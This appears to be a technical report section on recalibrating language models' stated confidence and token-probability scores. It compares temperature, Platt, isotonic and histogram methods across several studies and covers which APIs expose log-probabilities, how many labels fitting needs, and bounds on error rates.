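$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i \,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is its logit. Take a question that the model gets right half the time, and suppose it can state either 0.95 or 0.50. The better value, 0.50, has an expected squared error of 0.25, against 0.4525 for 0.95. If the model states 0.50 only 1% of the time, the signal in favour of it is 0.0020. If it states both values equally often, the signal is 0.0506, about 25 times as strong. A model that almost always states a high number therefore learns very slowly to state a lower one, even when the reward favours honesty. Wang and colleagues got better results by first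 training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values, which improved both calibration and ranking in the reinforcement learning that followed.

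## Experiments that recalibrate stated confidence and token scores

After instruction tuning, raw token probabilities and stated confidence both usually overstate how often the model is right. A few hundred labelled answers are often enough to lower their average to match the model's accuracy, and that alone gives a low expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions. Assigning every answer the same probability could give an equally low ECE, so it helps to know the ECE of that constant before reading the results.

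### The ECE of a constant score

Suppose a user ignores the model's confidence, measures accuracy on $n$ calibration questions, and assigns that accuracy as the probability for every answer in a test set of $m$ questions. All the test answers fall in one bin, so ECE is just the gap between the accuracies of the two sets. If both sets are random samples from the same pool, the gap is roughly normal with mean zero, and its average size is

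$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \sqrt{a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy in the pool. With 200 calibration questions, 1,000 test questions and an accuracy of 50%, this comes to 0.031. The constant's Brier score is close to $a(1-a)$, here 0.25. A corrected score that carries information should have a Brier score clearly below $a(1-a)$ and an AUROC well above 0.5.

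### Stated confidence in eleven small models

Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA, and gave an integer confidence with each answer. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration, and 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA for testing. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options before running any model because the file always listed the right one first.

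The table shows some of the 22 model-task combinations and the average over all 22. The "constant" column applies the formula above to each row. Shen chose each temperature to minimise ECE, not log loss, on the calibration set.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, constant (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
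| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.027 |
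| Average of all 22 | 55.9% | 0.538 | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

Platt scaling's advantage over temperature scaling comes mostly from eight combinations where accuracy was below one half and the fitted temperature reached the search limit of 100. In those eight, temperature scaling left an average ECE of 0.209, against 0.062 for Platt scaling. Shen says all eight ended within one percentage point of the theoretical floor, but in the table only five did, and the other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it. In the remaining 14 combinations, the averages were much closer, at 0.072 for temperature scaling and 0.051 for Platt scaling, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE in five. Shen therefore overstates the result in saying that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout.

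Correction did not always help. Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC, with a raw ECE of 0.023, and all three methods raised it. When the raw error is that small, a fit to 200 labels can easily introduce more error than it removes.

On average, the corrected scores had about twice the ECE expected of a constant. This does not make the constant a better score, because an informative score spreads its answers over several bins, and sampling noise in each bin adds to its ECE. But since an uninformative constant can also have a low ECE, the fall in ECE from 0.687 to 0.030 for Gemma3-1B is no evidence that its stated confidence is informative, and its AUROC of 0.516 suggests that it is nearly uninformative. Across the 22 combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655 and was below 0.5 in five.

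High accuracy didn't guarantee a useful confidence score. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination. Larger models had better raw calibration mainly because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which changed little with model size.

Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only three combinations of model and dataset had one. On ARC, the thresholds made little difference. Qwen2.5-14B's accepted 99.8% of the answers and cut the error rate from 8.2% to 8.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B's cut it from 12.1% to 10.8%. The threshold helped more for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where accepting 43.6% of the answers cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. Its confidence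 there was far more useful than Gemma3-1B's on ARC, even though its ECE after Platt scaling was worse (0.071 against 0.030).

### All four methods on the same stated numbers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared all four recalibrators on two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second turn. The researchers fitted each recalibrator on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen questions require short factual answers, while MMLU questions are multiple choice.

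| Model and dataset | ECE, raw | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.036 |

Temperature scaling worked on MMLU but left a large error on the short-answer questions. Qwen answered only about 20% of the NQOpen questions correctly. If it had stated a confidence above 0.5 every time, no temperature could have brought its ECE below about 0.30, and its ECE after scaling was almost exactly that. Platt scaling had the lowest error in three of the four rows and was close to the lowest in the fourth.

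Histogram binning raised ECE on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232, probably because of implementation details such as how the program set the bin edges and treated repeated scores. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because each half of MMLU contained about 7,000 answers. With ten bins, sampling error alone should then give an average ECE of at most about 0.02, however the answers are spread over the bins. Isotonic regression's ECE of 0.078 looks too high for the same reason. A difference between the halves is also an unlikely cause, since Platt scaling did well on the same split. These figures are therefore weak evidence against either method, but they show that binning stated numbers can make calibration much worse without an obvious warning.

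Zhao and colleagues also lowered stated confidence directly, by editing the models' activations while the models rated their answers. For Llama on PopQA, an editing strength of 0.6 gave an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.161. At a strength of 0.5, ECE was worse (0.063) but the Brier score was better (0.146). Choosing the strength by ECE would have discarded some of the information in the confidence score.

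### Clustered numbers

Stated confidences cluster at a few round values, which causes several problems for binning. Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

When many answers have the same stated confidence, it may be impossible to form bins of equal size without splitting them up. If 600 of 1,000 answers state 0.95, a program that makes ten bins of 100 has to split those 600 across six bins. It would then estimate six frequencies for the same stated confidence, and any differences between them would be noise. If the program merges the six bins instead, at most five bins remain, and one of them holds most of the data.

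Equal-width bins avoid this, but round numbers tend to fall exactly on their edges. Suppose a model states 0.90 on 100 answers and gets 85 right, and states 0.95 on another 100 and gets all of them right. If 0.90 goes in the bin below the one containing 0.95, each bin has an error of 0.05, and ECE is 0.05. If both scores go in the same bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.925, and ECE is zero. Libraries differ on which bin includes the edge, so two correct programs can report different errors for the same answers.

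With so few values, the simplest choice is to give each value that occurs often enough its own bin and merge rare values into a neighbouring bin. The same bins can be used for fitting and for measuring ECE. Having few values still limits how finely a threshold can separate answers, since eight values allow at most eight non-empty sets of accepted answers. Isotonic regression reduces that number further by merging values, and in Shen's worst cases it gave every answer the same score.

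#### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

A user who has token probabilities can break up clusters of identical stated scores by combining the two kinds of score. The hybrid in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* is the expected value over possible digits. For example, a model might write "90" for two answers. If it gave 90 a probability of 0.98 and 80 a probability of 0.02 for the first answer, the expected value is 89.8. If it gave 90 a probability of 0.55 and 70 a probability of 0.45 for the second, the expected value is 81.

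The hybrid can therefore improve the ranking, which a recalibrator fitted to the written number could not do. It doesn't correct overconfidence, because if nearly all the probability is on numbers from 85 to 100, the expected value also falls in that range. The hybrid still needs a recalibrator, which now has a nearly continuous input.

The program can miscalculate the expected value when a number takes two tokens. Suppose the model would write 95 with probability 0.7 and 80 with probability 0.3, for a true expected value of 90.5. If it writes 95, the program has the probabilities for the first digit and for the second digit after a 9, but not for the second digit after an 8. The expected first digit is then 8.7 and the expected second digit is 5, which gives 92. With the same probabilities for 99 and 80, the program would get 96 instead of 93.3 if the model wrote 99. Models whose tokenizers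 treat every number up to 100 as one token avoid this error.

### Both scores on the same questions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recalibrated both stated confidence and token scores for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and converted them to multiple choice with four options, using 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for testing.

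The token score was the probability of the chosen option, corrected with a temperature fitted to minimise ECE. For stated confidence, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase came with a range, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The midpoint served as the score, which was then corrected with isotonic regression.

| Model | Stated ECE, raw | Stated ECE, isotonic | Token ECE, raw | Token ECE, temperature | Stated AUROC | Token AUROC |
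|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

After correction, stated confidence has the lower ECE for every model, averaging 0.014 against 0.064 for the token score. The token score has the higher AUROC for every model, averaging 0.690 against 0.561. AUROC matters more here because further correction may remove the token score's remaining calibration error, but no monotone map can make stated confidence rank answers as well as the token score does. The token score had only a one-parameter correction, and a second map, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the chosen option's probability, could lower its ECE further.

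GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. A single confidence value fitted to 1,000 answers and applied to 1,000 new ones would have an expected ECE of 0.017. Most of the reason for GPT-4o's low ECE of 0.001 can therefore be that its average confidence matches its accuracy, and part of the reason can be luck.

The AUROC of GPT-4o's token score is 0.90 in the main text but 0.746 in the supplement's table. Even the lower figure is well above the AUROC of stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unchanged by both corrections, but for the reasons given earlier, this is only approximately true of isotonic regression and of a temperature applied to four options.

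The correlation between the two scores was only 0.32 to 0.43. Stated confidence may therefore contain some information that the token score lacks, and a recalibrator that uses both might do better than one that uses either alone. But the part of stated confidence unrelated to the token score could be noise.

#### Separating rescaling from new information

Nikas and colleagues also corrected both scores on the same tasks, using seven open models, MMLU, TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one reading. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, which extends Platt scaling by giving $p$ and $1-p$ separate weights:

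$$q = \sigma\big(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c\big)$$

When $a = b$, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. The extra parameter lets the map curve differently near 0 and near 1, which may suit a score that is badly overconfident near 1 but reasonably calibrated at lower values.

Before recalibration, the stated confidences were far less well calibrated than the token scores. Recalibration greatly reduced the error of the token scores. The paper shows the recalibrated results only in graphs, so the two cannot be compared exactly from them.

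Its most useful experiment here tests whether other ways of improving confidence still help after recalibration. The researchers either added a fixed direction to a model's activations during use or fine-tuned the model. They applied the same recalibrators to the original and changed versions, and compared them on a measure of how much a user would gain by acting on the score. For the token score, the gain from adding a direction remained after recalibration in only one of the seven models, Llama-3.3-70B. In the other six, adding the direction had apparently done little that a simple recalibration map could not do. Fine-tuning often kept an advantage after recalibration, which suggests that it had made the scores more informative.

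### Token scores in mathematical reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, its confidence can be calculated from the token probabilities of the final answer or of the whole response. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of maths word problems. The whole-response score had the lower raw ECE for every pairing of model and dataset, although the confidence intervals overlapped in some. Once the reasoning is written, the final answer has a probability close to 1, but uncertainty appears earlier in the response as slightly lower probabilities spread over many tokens.

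Platt scaling and isotonic regression generally lowered ECE on problems from the same dataset. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples. This is not very surprising, because at 80% accuracy even a constant confidence fitted to 50 answers would have an expected ECE of about 0.05 on a large test set. Fifty labels can correct a large average error, but they provide little information about how the correction should vary with the original score.

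According to the abstract of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, recalibration can recover useful signals from poorly calibrated scores. This works only if the ranking of the scores already contains the information. For example, answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look similar, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. If answers with the higher score are right more often, a recalibrator can map the two scores to, say, 0.6 and 0.9. If the program first rounds both probabilities to 1, the recalibrator can't distinguish them.

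Ma and colleagues also tried two scores that need extra computation. One was P(True), the probability that the model calls its own answer true. Appending the verification question to the original response, instead of asking it in a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the extra tokens to process by 88%. The other score used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The researchers kept the reasoning fixed, ran the model several times with different parts switched off, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. This variation revealed uncertainty even when the answer did not change, but measuring it requires access to the model's weights.

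### Token scores in code revision

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* shows most clearly that a score can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. The study tested 14 open models on repairing bugs, fixing security flaws and carrying out reviewers' requests. It used Platt scaling rather than temperature scaling because Platt scaling has an intercept and is therefore more general. The scaling was fitted on 1,615 to 1,917 separate examples for each task.

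The study compared the length-normalised likelihood of the whole revision with the probability of its least likely token. It also counted how many of ten equal-width bins the corrected scores occupied. The table gives results for four of the larger models on bug repair, where a revision counted as correct only if it matched the developer's fix. The "constant" column is $a(1-a)$.

| Model | Success rate | Brier, constant | Whole revision: ECE | Brier | Bins | Least likely token: ECE | Brier | Bins |
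|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32.8% | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.9% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 7 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 40.5% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 38.0% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 8 |

For the first three models, the whole-revision score had the lower ECE, but its Brier score was almost the same as that of a constant prediction. The least likely token had a slightly higher ECE and a clearly better Brier score. The Brier scores probably differ because most tokens in a repair copy existing code and have probabilities near 1, so an average over all of them hides the few decisions that determine whether the fix works.

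On this task, the corrected whole-revision scores fell into one bin for three of the 14 models, two bins for eight and three bins for the other three. The study leaves out the ECE and Brier score when the scores fill only one bin, which is a sensible rule for any table of corrected scores.

#### A recalibrator can flatten a useful score

A raw score can carry information even when the recalibrated output is nearly constant. On the code-review task, the whole-revision scores ranked right and wrong answers better than the least likely token did, but after Platt scaling they fell into at most three bins.

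The study applied Platt scaling to the raw probability and penalised large slopes, as standard software does. If the raw scores run from 0.97 to 0.99, and the right correction maps 0.97 to 0.3 and 0.99 to 0.7, the log-odds of the output must rise by 1.69 while the input rises by only 0.02. This needs a slope of about 85. Because of the penalty, the fitted map is flatter than that. If the input were the log-odds, which run from 3.48 to 4.60, a slope of 1.5 would be enough. When a corrected score is nearly constant but its raw AUROC is well above 0.5, changing the input or weakening the penalty is worth trying before discarding the score.

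The results also depended on how success was defined. For security fixes, the study used a second label based on whether the revised code passed a static analysis tool, which checks code for faults without running it. CodeLlama-7B's fixes passed 40.2% of the time, so predicting 40.2% for every fix would give a Brier score of 0.24. After correction, all five token scores in the study also had Brier scores of 0.24, with ECEs of 0.02 to 0.04. They were calibrated but barely helped identify the fixes that would fail.

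Replacing the single Platt map with separate maps for clusters of similar revisions lowered calibration error further, especially on the code-review task. However, the reported results use the cluster settings that did best on the study's calibration metrics, so the gain could be smaller on new code.

### Transfer to other prompts and tasks

A recalibrator learns how scores related to outcomes in its calibration set. In all 20 of Kim and Kang's combinations of model and dataset, a recalibrator fitted under one prompt raised the Brier score when applied under another. The answers and labels were the same under both prompts, but the token scores differed.

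A map that corrects underconfidence in one prompt can create severe overconfidence in another, as a simplified case shows. The mean token score reported earlier was about 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 in the prompt that produced the answer. Suppose accuracy is 45%. A map fitted after the bare question has to raise 0.15 to 0.45, which adds 1.53 to the log-odds. Adding the same amount to 0.73 gives 0.93, far above the 45% accuracy.

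A change of task can be just as harmful for stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B, the values were 3.24 and 57.8. Shen also tested whether models and tasks could share a temperature, using the 14 model-task combinations where the fitted value stayed within the search range. The average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything and 0.155 with one per task. Only a separate temperature for each combination lowered it substantially, to 0.072.

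Thresholds didn't transfer either. Shen chose thresholds on ARC to keep the error rate at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA for five models. All five exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. With separate temperatures for the two tasks, Gemma3-12B's error rate fell from 32.6% to 20.9%, but it now answered only 34.8% of the questions. Llama3.1-8B's error rate stayed at about 50%. The difference fits their AUROCs on TruthfulQA, 0.640 for Gemma3-12B and 0.519 for Llama3.1-8B, because a new temperature can correct a threshold only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

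A recalibration map fitted on one dataset can fail on another, even when both cover the same kind of task. In the code-revision study, the maps for the code-review task were fitted on a large, noisy set of GitHub reviews and tested on a smaller set that people had checked by hand. CodeLlama-70B matched the developer's revision in 51.8% of the test cases. Its corrected whole-revision score had an ECE of 0.31 and a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting the test accuracy. The model probably had a lower success rate on the noisier reviews, which would have made the map's probabilities too low for the test set.

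Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other, as Ma and colleagues often found between maths datasets and between models. The range of scores may be one cause. Suppose an easy dataset produces scores from 0.97 to 0.99 and a hard one produces scores from 0.80 to 0.99. An isotonic map fitted to the hard dataset covers every score in the easy one, but a map fitted to the easy dataset was fitted without any scores below 0.97, so it would typically assign an answer scored 0.80 the same probability as one scored 0.97.

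## Fitting a recalibrator through an API that returns only text

Most agent developers reach the model through an API. Several of the most capable models now return no token probabilities, so a stated confidence is the only score a single reply can contain. Recalibrating stated confidence doesn't require logits, but it does require labelled outcomes, and the number of outcomes limits how much anyone can claim about the corrected score.

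### Which services return token probabilities

OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions API describes one setting that returns the log-probability of every token in the reply and another that adds up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, though the service sometimes returns fewer than requested. The newer Responses API has a similar option, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the same fields for each output token.

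According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove these settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it, so developers using them have to choose between reasoning and token probabilities.

The setting is worth testing before use. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that such requests had begun to fail on GPT-5.2 even with reasoning off. Another found that GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the written token but an empty list of alternatives.

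Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025). Later models do not return them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models did not through either of Google's APIs. Someone replied on the forum that this was intended for all 3.X models. That is weaker evidence than a reference page, but it fits what J_Kvt observed.

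Anthropic runs an endpoint that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. It ignores the log-probability setting and allows only one sample per request. These limits are specific to that endpoint and don't show what Anthropic's own API returns.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, up to 20 alternatives per token |
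| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible endpoint | None |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | All logits |

### What each kind of access permits

All four recalibrators work at every level of access. The level of access determines which raw score they can use and whether temperature scaling can account for several options or only two outcomes.

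| What the user receives | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling, isotonic regression, histogram binning |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | Over all options | On the chosen option's probability |
| A list of top tokens | Over all options that are on the list | On the chosen option's probability |
| A published probability for each option | Over all options | On the highest probability |
| A single published confidence | Two outcomes only | On the published number |
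| Text | Two outcomes, or all options if the model states a probability for each | On the stated number |

A list of 20 tokens is enough for most token scores in this report. P(True) needs only the tokens for "True" and "False", and a multiple-choice question needs only the option letters. If a letter is missing from the list, the probability of the last token listed is a usable upper limit on that letter's probability.

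The user can't apply a temperature to the whole vocabulary with only the list. Suppose the top token has probability 0.90, the other 19 listed tokens share 0.09 equally, and unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 2, the top token falls to 0.39 if there are three unlisted tokens, but to 0.03 if there are 100,000. The user cannot tell these cases apart from the list. The user can instead keep only the valid options, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and apply the temperature to those.

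### The fitting procedure

Fitting a recalibrator for stated confidence requires pairs of a stated number and an outcome. Most of the work is making sure that later numbers come from the same process as those in the pairs.

1. **Define the event.** Write down its grading rules before collecting any cases.
2. **Fix everything that produces the number.** This includes the prompt, the scale, the number of decimals, the model version and the reasoning effort.
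3. **Collect cases from real use.** Store each reply in full, together with the number the parser read from it, before anyone knows the outcome.
4. **Label the outcomes.** Grade cases with low stated confidence as carefully as the rest. An action that a reviewer blocks has no observed outcome, a problem for the next section.
5. **Set test cases aside.** Keep all the actions from one agent run on the same side of the split, because they tend to succeed or fail together.
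6. **Fit the map and test it once.** Compare its Brier score with that of a constant equal to the calibration set's base rate, and report AUROC too.
7. **Decide in advance when to refit.**

The parser needs more care than it usually gets. Shen asked for a letter, a comma and a whole number, and tried a strict parser first. If that failed, a second parser accepted a reply only if it could recover a valid letter, and read a confidence only if the number was unambiguous. It never tried to recover answers from refusals. Answers without a confidence counted toward accuracy but not calibration, and unusable replies went to a person. Ten of the eleven models followed the format in over 96% of replies. Llama3.2-1B did so in only 27.7%, but the second parser raised its share of usable confidences to 71.6%.

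Changing the prompt requires new labels, because a map fitted under the old prompt may no longer fit. Kim and Kang found this for token scores, but there is less evidence on stated confidence. Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA. The median stated confidence was still between 0.90 and 0.95, and correction still brought ECE to 0.09 or less. The models were therefore still overconfident under the new wording, but the test did not show whether a map fitted under one prompt works under the other.

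Model versions are also retired. OpenAI lists a shutdown date of April 1, 2027 for the version of GPT-5.1 dated November 13, 2025, so any map fitted to that version expires with it. The backend that runs a version can also change, and developers can log the `system_fingerprint` field in OpenAI's responses to notice when it does.

A refit should follow any change of model, prompt or source of tasks. Slower changes need a regular check on fresh labels. If the corrected probabilities of $n$ new cases average $\bar q$, the observed frequency should usually fall within two standard errors of it:

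$$\left| \bar y - \bar q \right| \le 2 \sqrt{\frac{\bar q (1-\bar q)}{n}}$$

With $\bar q = 0.57$, the limit is 0.10 for 100 new cases and 0.05 for 400. A monthly check on 100 cases could easily miss a fall of five percentage points in the success rate.

### Recalibrating a published confidence: the Laya model

Khan and Misri applied a similar procedure to Laya, the small open model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They used only the published probabilities, as a user without access to the logits would have to. Their data were 1,065 synthetic items, mostly support tickets, hardware reports and short texts in several languages.

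Laya publishes two numbers that a user could take for confidence. `answer_confidence` is the highest option probability. The field named `confidence` is, for questions with more than two options, a measure of how concentrated the distribution $p$ is over the $k$ options:

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log k}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

If three options have probabilities 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14, `answer_confidence` is 0.72 and `confidence` is 0.28. On the test items with more than two options, Laya was right 68.8% of the time. `answer_confidence` averaged 0.718 on these items, with an ECE of 0.072, while `confidence` averaged 0.469, with an ECE of 0.307. `confidence` is not a probability of being right, but it could still serve as input to a recalibrator because the two fields ranked answers about equally well.

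#### Errors that cancel

Over all the items, `answer_confidence` had an ECE of 0.073, but when Khan and Misri grouped the questions by type and number of options, the groups' ECEs averaged 0.143. On the 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy was 0.722. On the 681 with three to five options, it was underconfident by 0.054. The overall ECE was lower because these two errors partly cancelled.

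To find out which errors were larger than chance would explain, they simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. In 95% of simulations, the twelve-option group had an ECE below 0.036, far less than the observed 0.225. The same 95% limit for the larger group was 0.052, just below its observed ECE of 0.054. A group of 25 yes-or-no questions had an ECE of 0.154, which chance could explain because it was below that group's limit of 0.195.

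Fitting a single temperature to all the questions raised overall ECE to 0.173. The fitted temperature, 2.43, flattened the probabilities for the larger group, questions with three to five options, even though they were already too low. Fitting each group separately gave temperatures of 0.75 for three to five options and 4.20 for twelve, and the average group ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.073, measured by cross-fitting, which splits the data into five parts and corrects each part with a map fitted on the other four.

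#### How far the correction carries over

The random split favours the correction, because one language model wrote and labelled all the items. Khan and Misri therefore also fitted the temperatures on six of their seven item sets and tested them on the seventh. The average group ECE was then 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the seven sets. The correction helped 31 of the 33 versions of the model with the random split, but only 21 when they held out a whole set.

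Even a superficial change in the input can worsen accuracy and calibration. Converting four of the sets to upper case lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the average group ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram map fitted on the original text reduced the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the upper-case text reduced it to 0.116.

#### What the user gains

The researchers then looked for a threshold that would keep errors among accepted answers at 10%.

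| Rule | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the published confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold after separate temperatures | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A separate threshold for each group, no recalibration | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Recalibration let the user accept almost seven times as many answers, but setting a separate threshold for each group on the raw numbers did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from treating the groups differently, which supports the earlier suggestion to fit an agent's file reads and deletions separately.

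The labels also came from a language model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. A second language model agreed with at least 94% of the labels in every set, and removing the 37 disputed items hardly changed the result. Both models could still make the same errors.

### How many labels the methods need

More labels reduce the random error in a fitted map. If the map has the right shape and the corrected probabilities are all close to $a$, large-sample theory puts the typical error at about

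$$\sqrt{\frac{d \, a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ the number of labels. The table applies this at $a = 0.5$.

| Method | Parameters | Labels for a typical error of 0.10 | Labels for a typical error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | 10 | 250 | 1,000 |

The table omits isotonic regression, whose number of blocks depends on the data.

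These figures leave out the error from a recalibration map of the wrong shape, which more labels cannot remove. Temperature scaling, for example, cannot move a stated 0.90 below 0.5. Khan and Misri cite *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) for both sides of this trade-off: histogram binning needs more samples, while Platt and temperature scaling are less well calibrated than published results suggest. Published results look better partly because measured ECE can understate the error of a smooth map, since opposite errors within a bin cancel.

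Guaranteeing every bin costs far more than a small average error does. If the user fixes $B$ bins before seeing any labels, Hoeffding's inequality puts all the bins' frequencies within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when each bin contains

$$n_m \ge \frac{\ln(2B/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. Ten bins, an error of 0.10 and 95% confidence require 300 cases per bin, or 3,000 in all. The bound is conservative, but it does show why a few hundred labels cannot certify a ten-bin map.

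Khan and Misri measured how many labels each method needs by limiting the number available per group. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group to bring the average group ECE below 65% of its original value, Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. This order matches the theory. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 labels upward, and with up to 320 it reached an average group ECE of 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling. However, their temperature scaling used the probabilities of all the options. Temperature scaling is more restricted when it has only a single stated number, so Platt scaling is probably the better default once there are about 50 labels with enough of both outcomes.

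For rare events, the number of positive cases matters more than the total. The relative standard error of an estimated harm rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ harmful cases, so 10 cases give an error of about 32%. At a harm rate of 1%, collecting 10 cases takes about 1,000 labelled actions, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 10,000. In the earlier example, where an agent's two groups of actions had true harm rates of 1% and 3%, the expected difference would reach twice its standard error with about 390 labelled actions in each group.

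### Certificates for an error or harm rate

A user who only wants to limit errors among accepted answers can skip the recalibrator and bound the error rate directly. Suppose $n$ calibration cases lie above a threshold and $k$ of them are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $u$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} u^j (1-u)^{n-j} = \delta$$

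With $\delta = 0.05$, the true error rate is below $u$ with 95% confidence if the cases are independent and later cases come from the same distribution. If the user tries several thresholds and keeps the best, one may pass by luck, so Shen divided $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. Platt scaling the stated confidence with a positive slope doesn't change the result, since the scaled and unscaled versions accept the same answers. The proof doesn't cover isotonic regression, whose levels depend on the labels.

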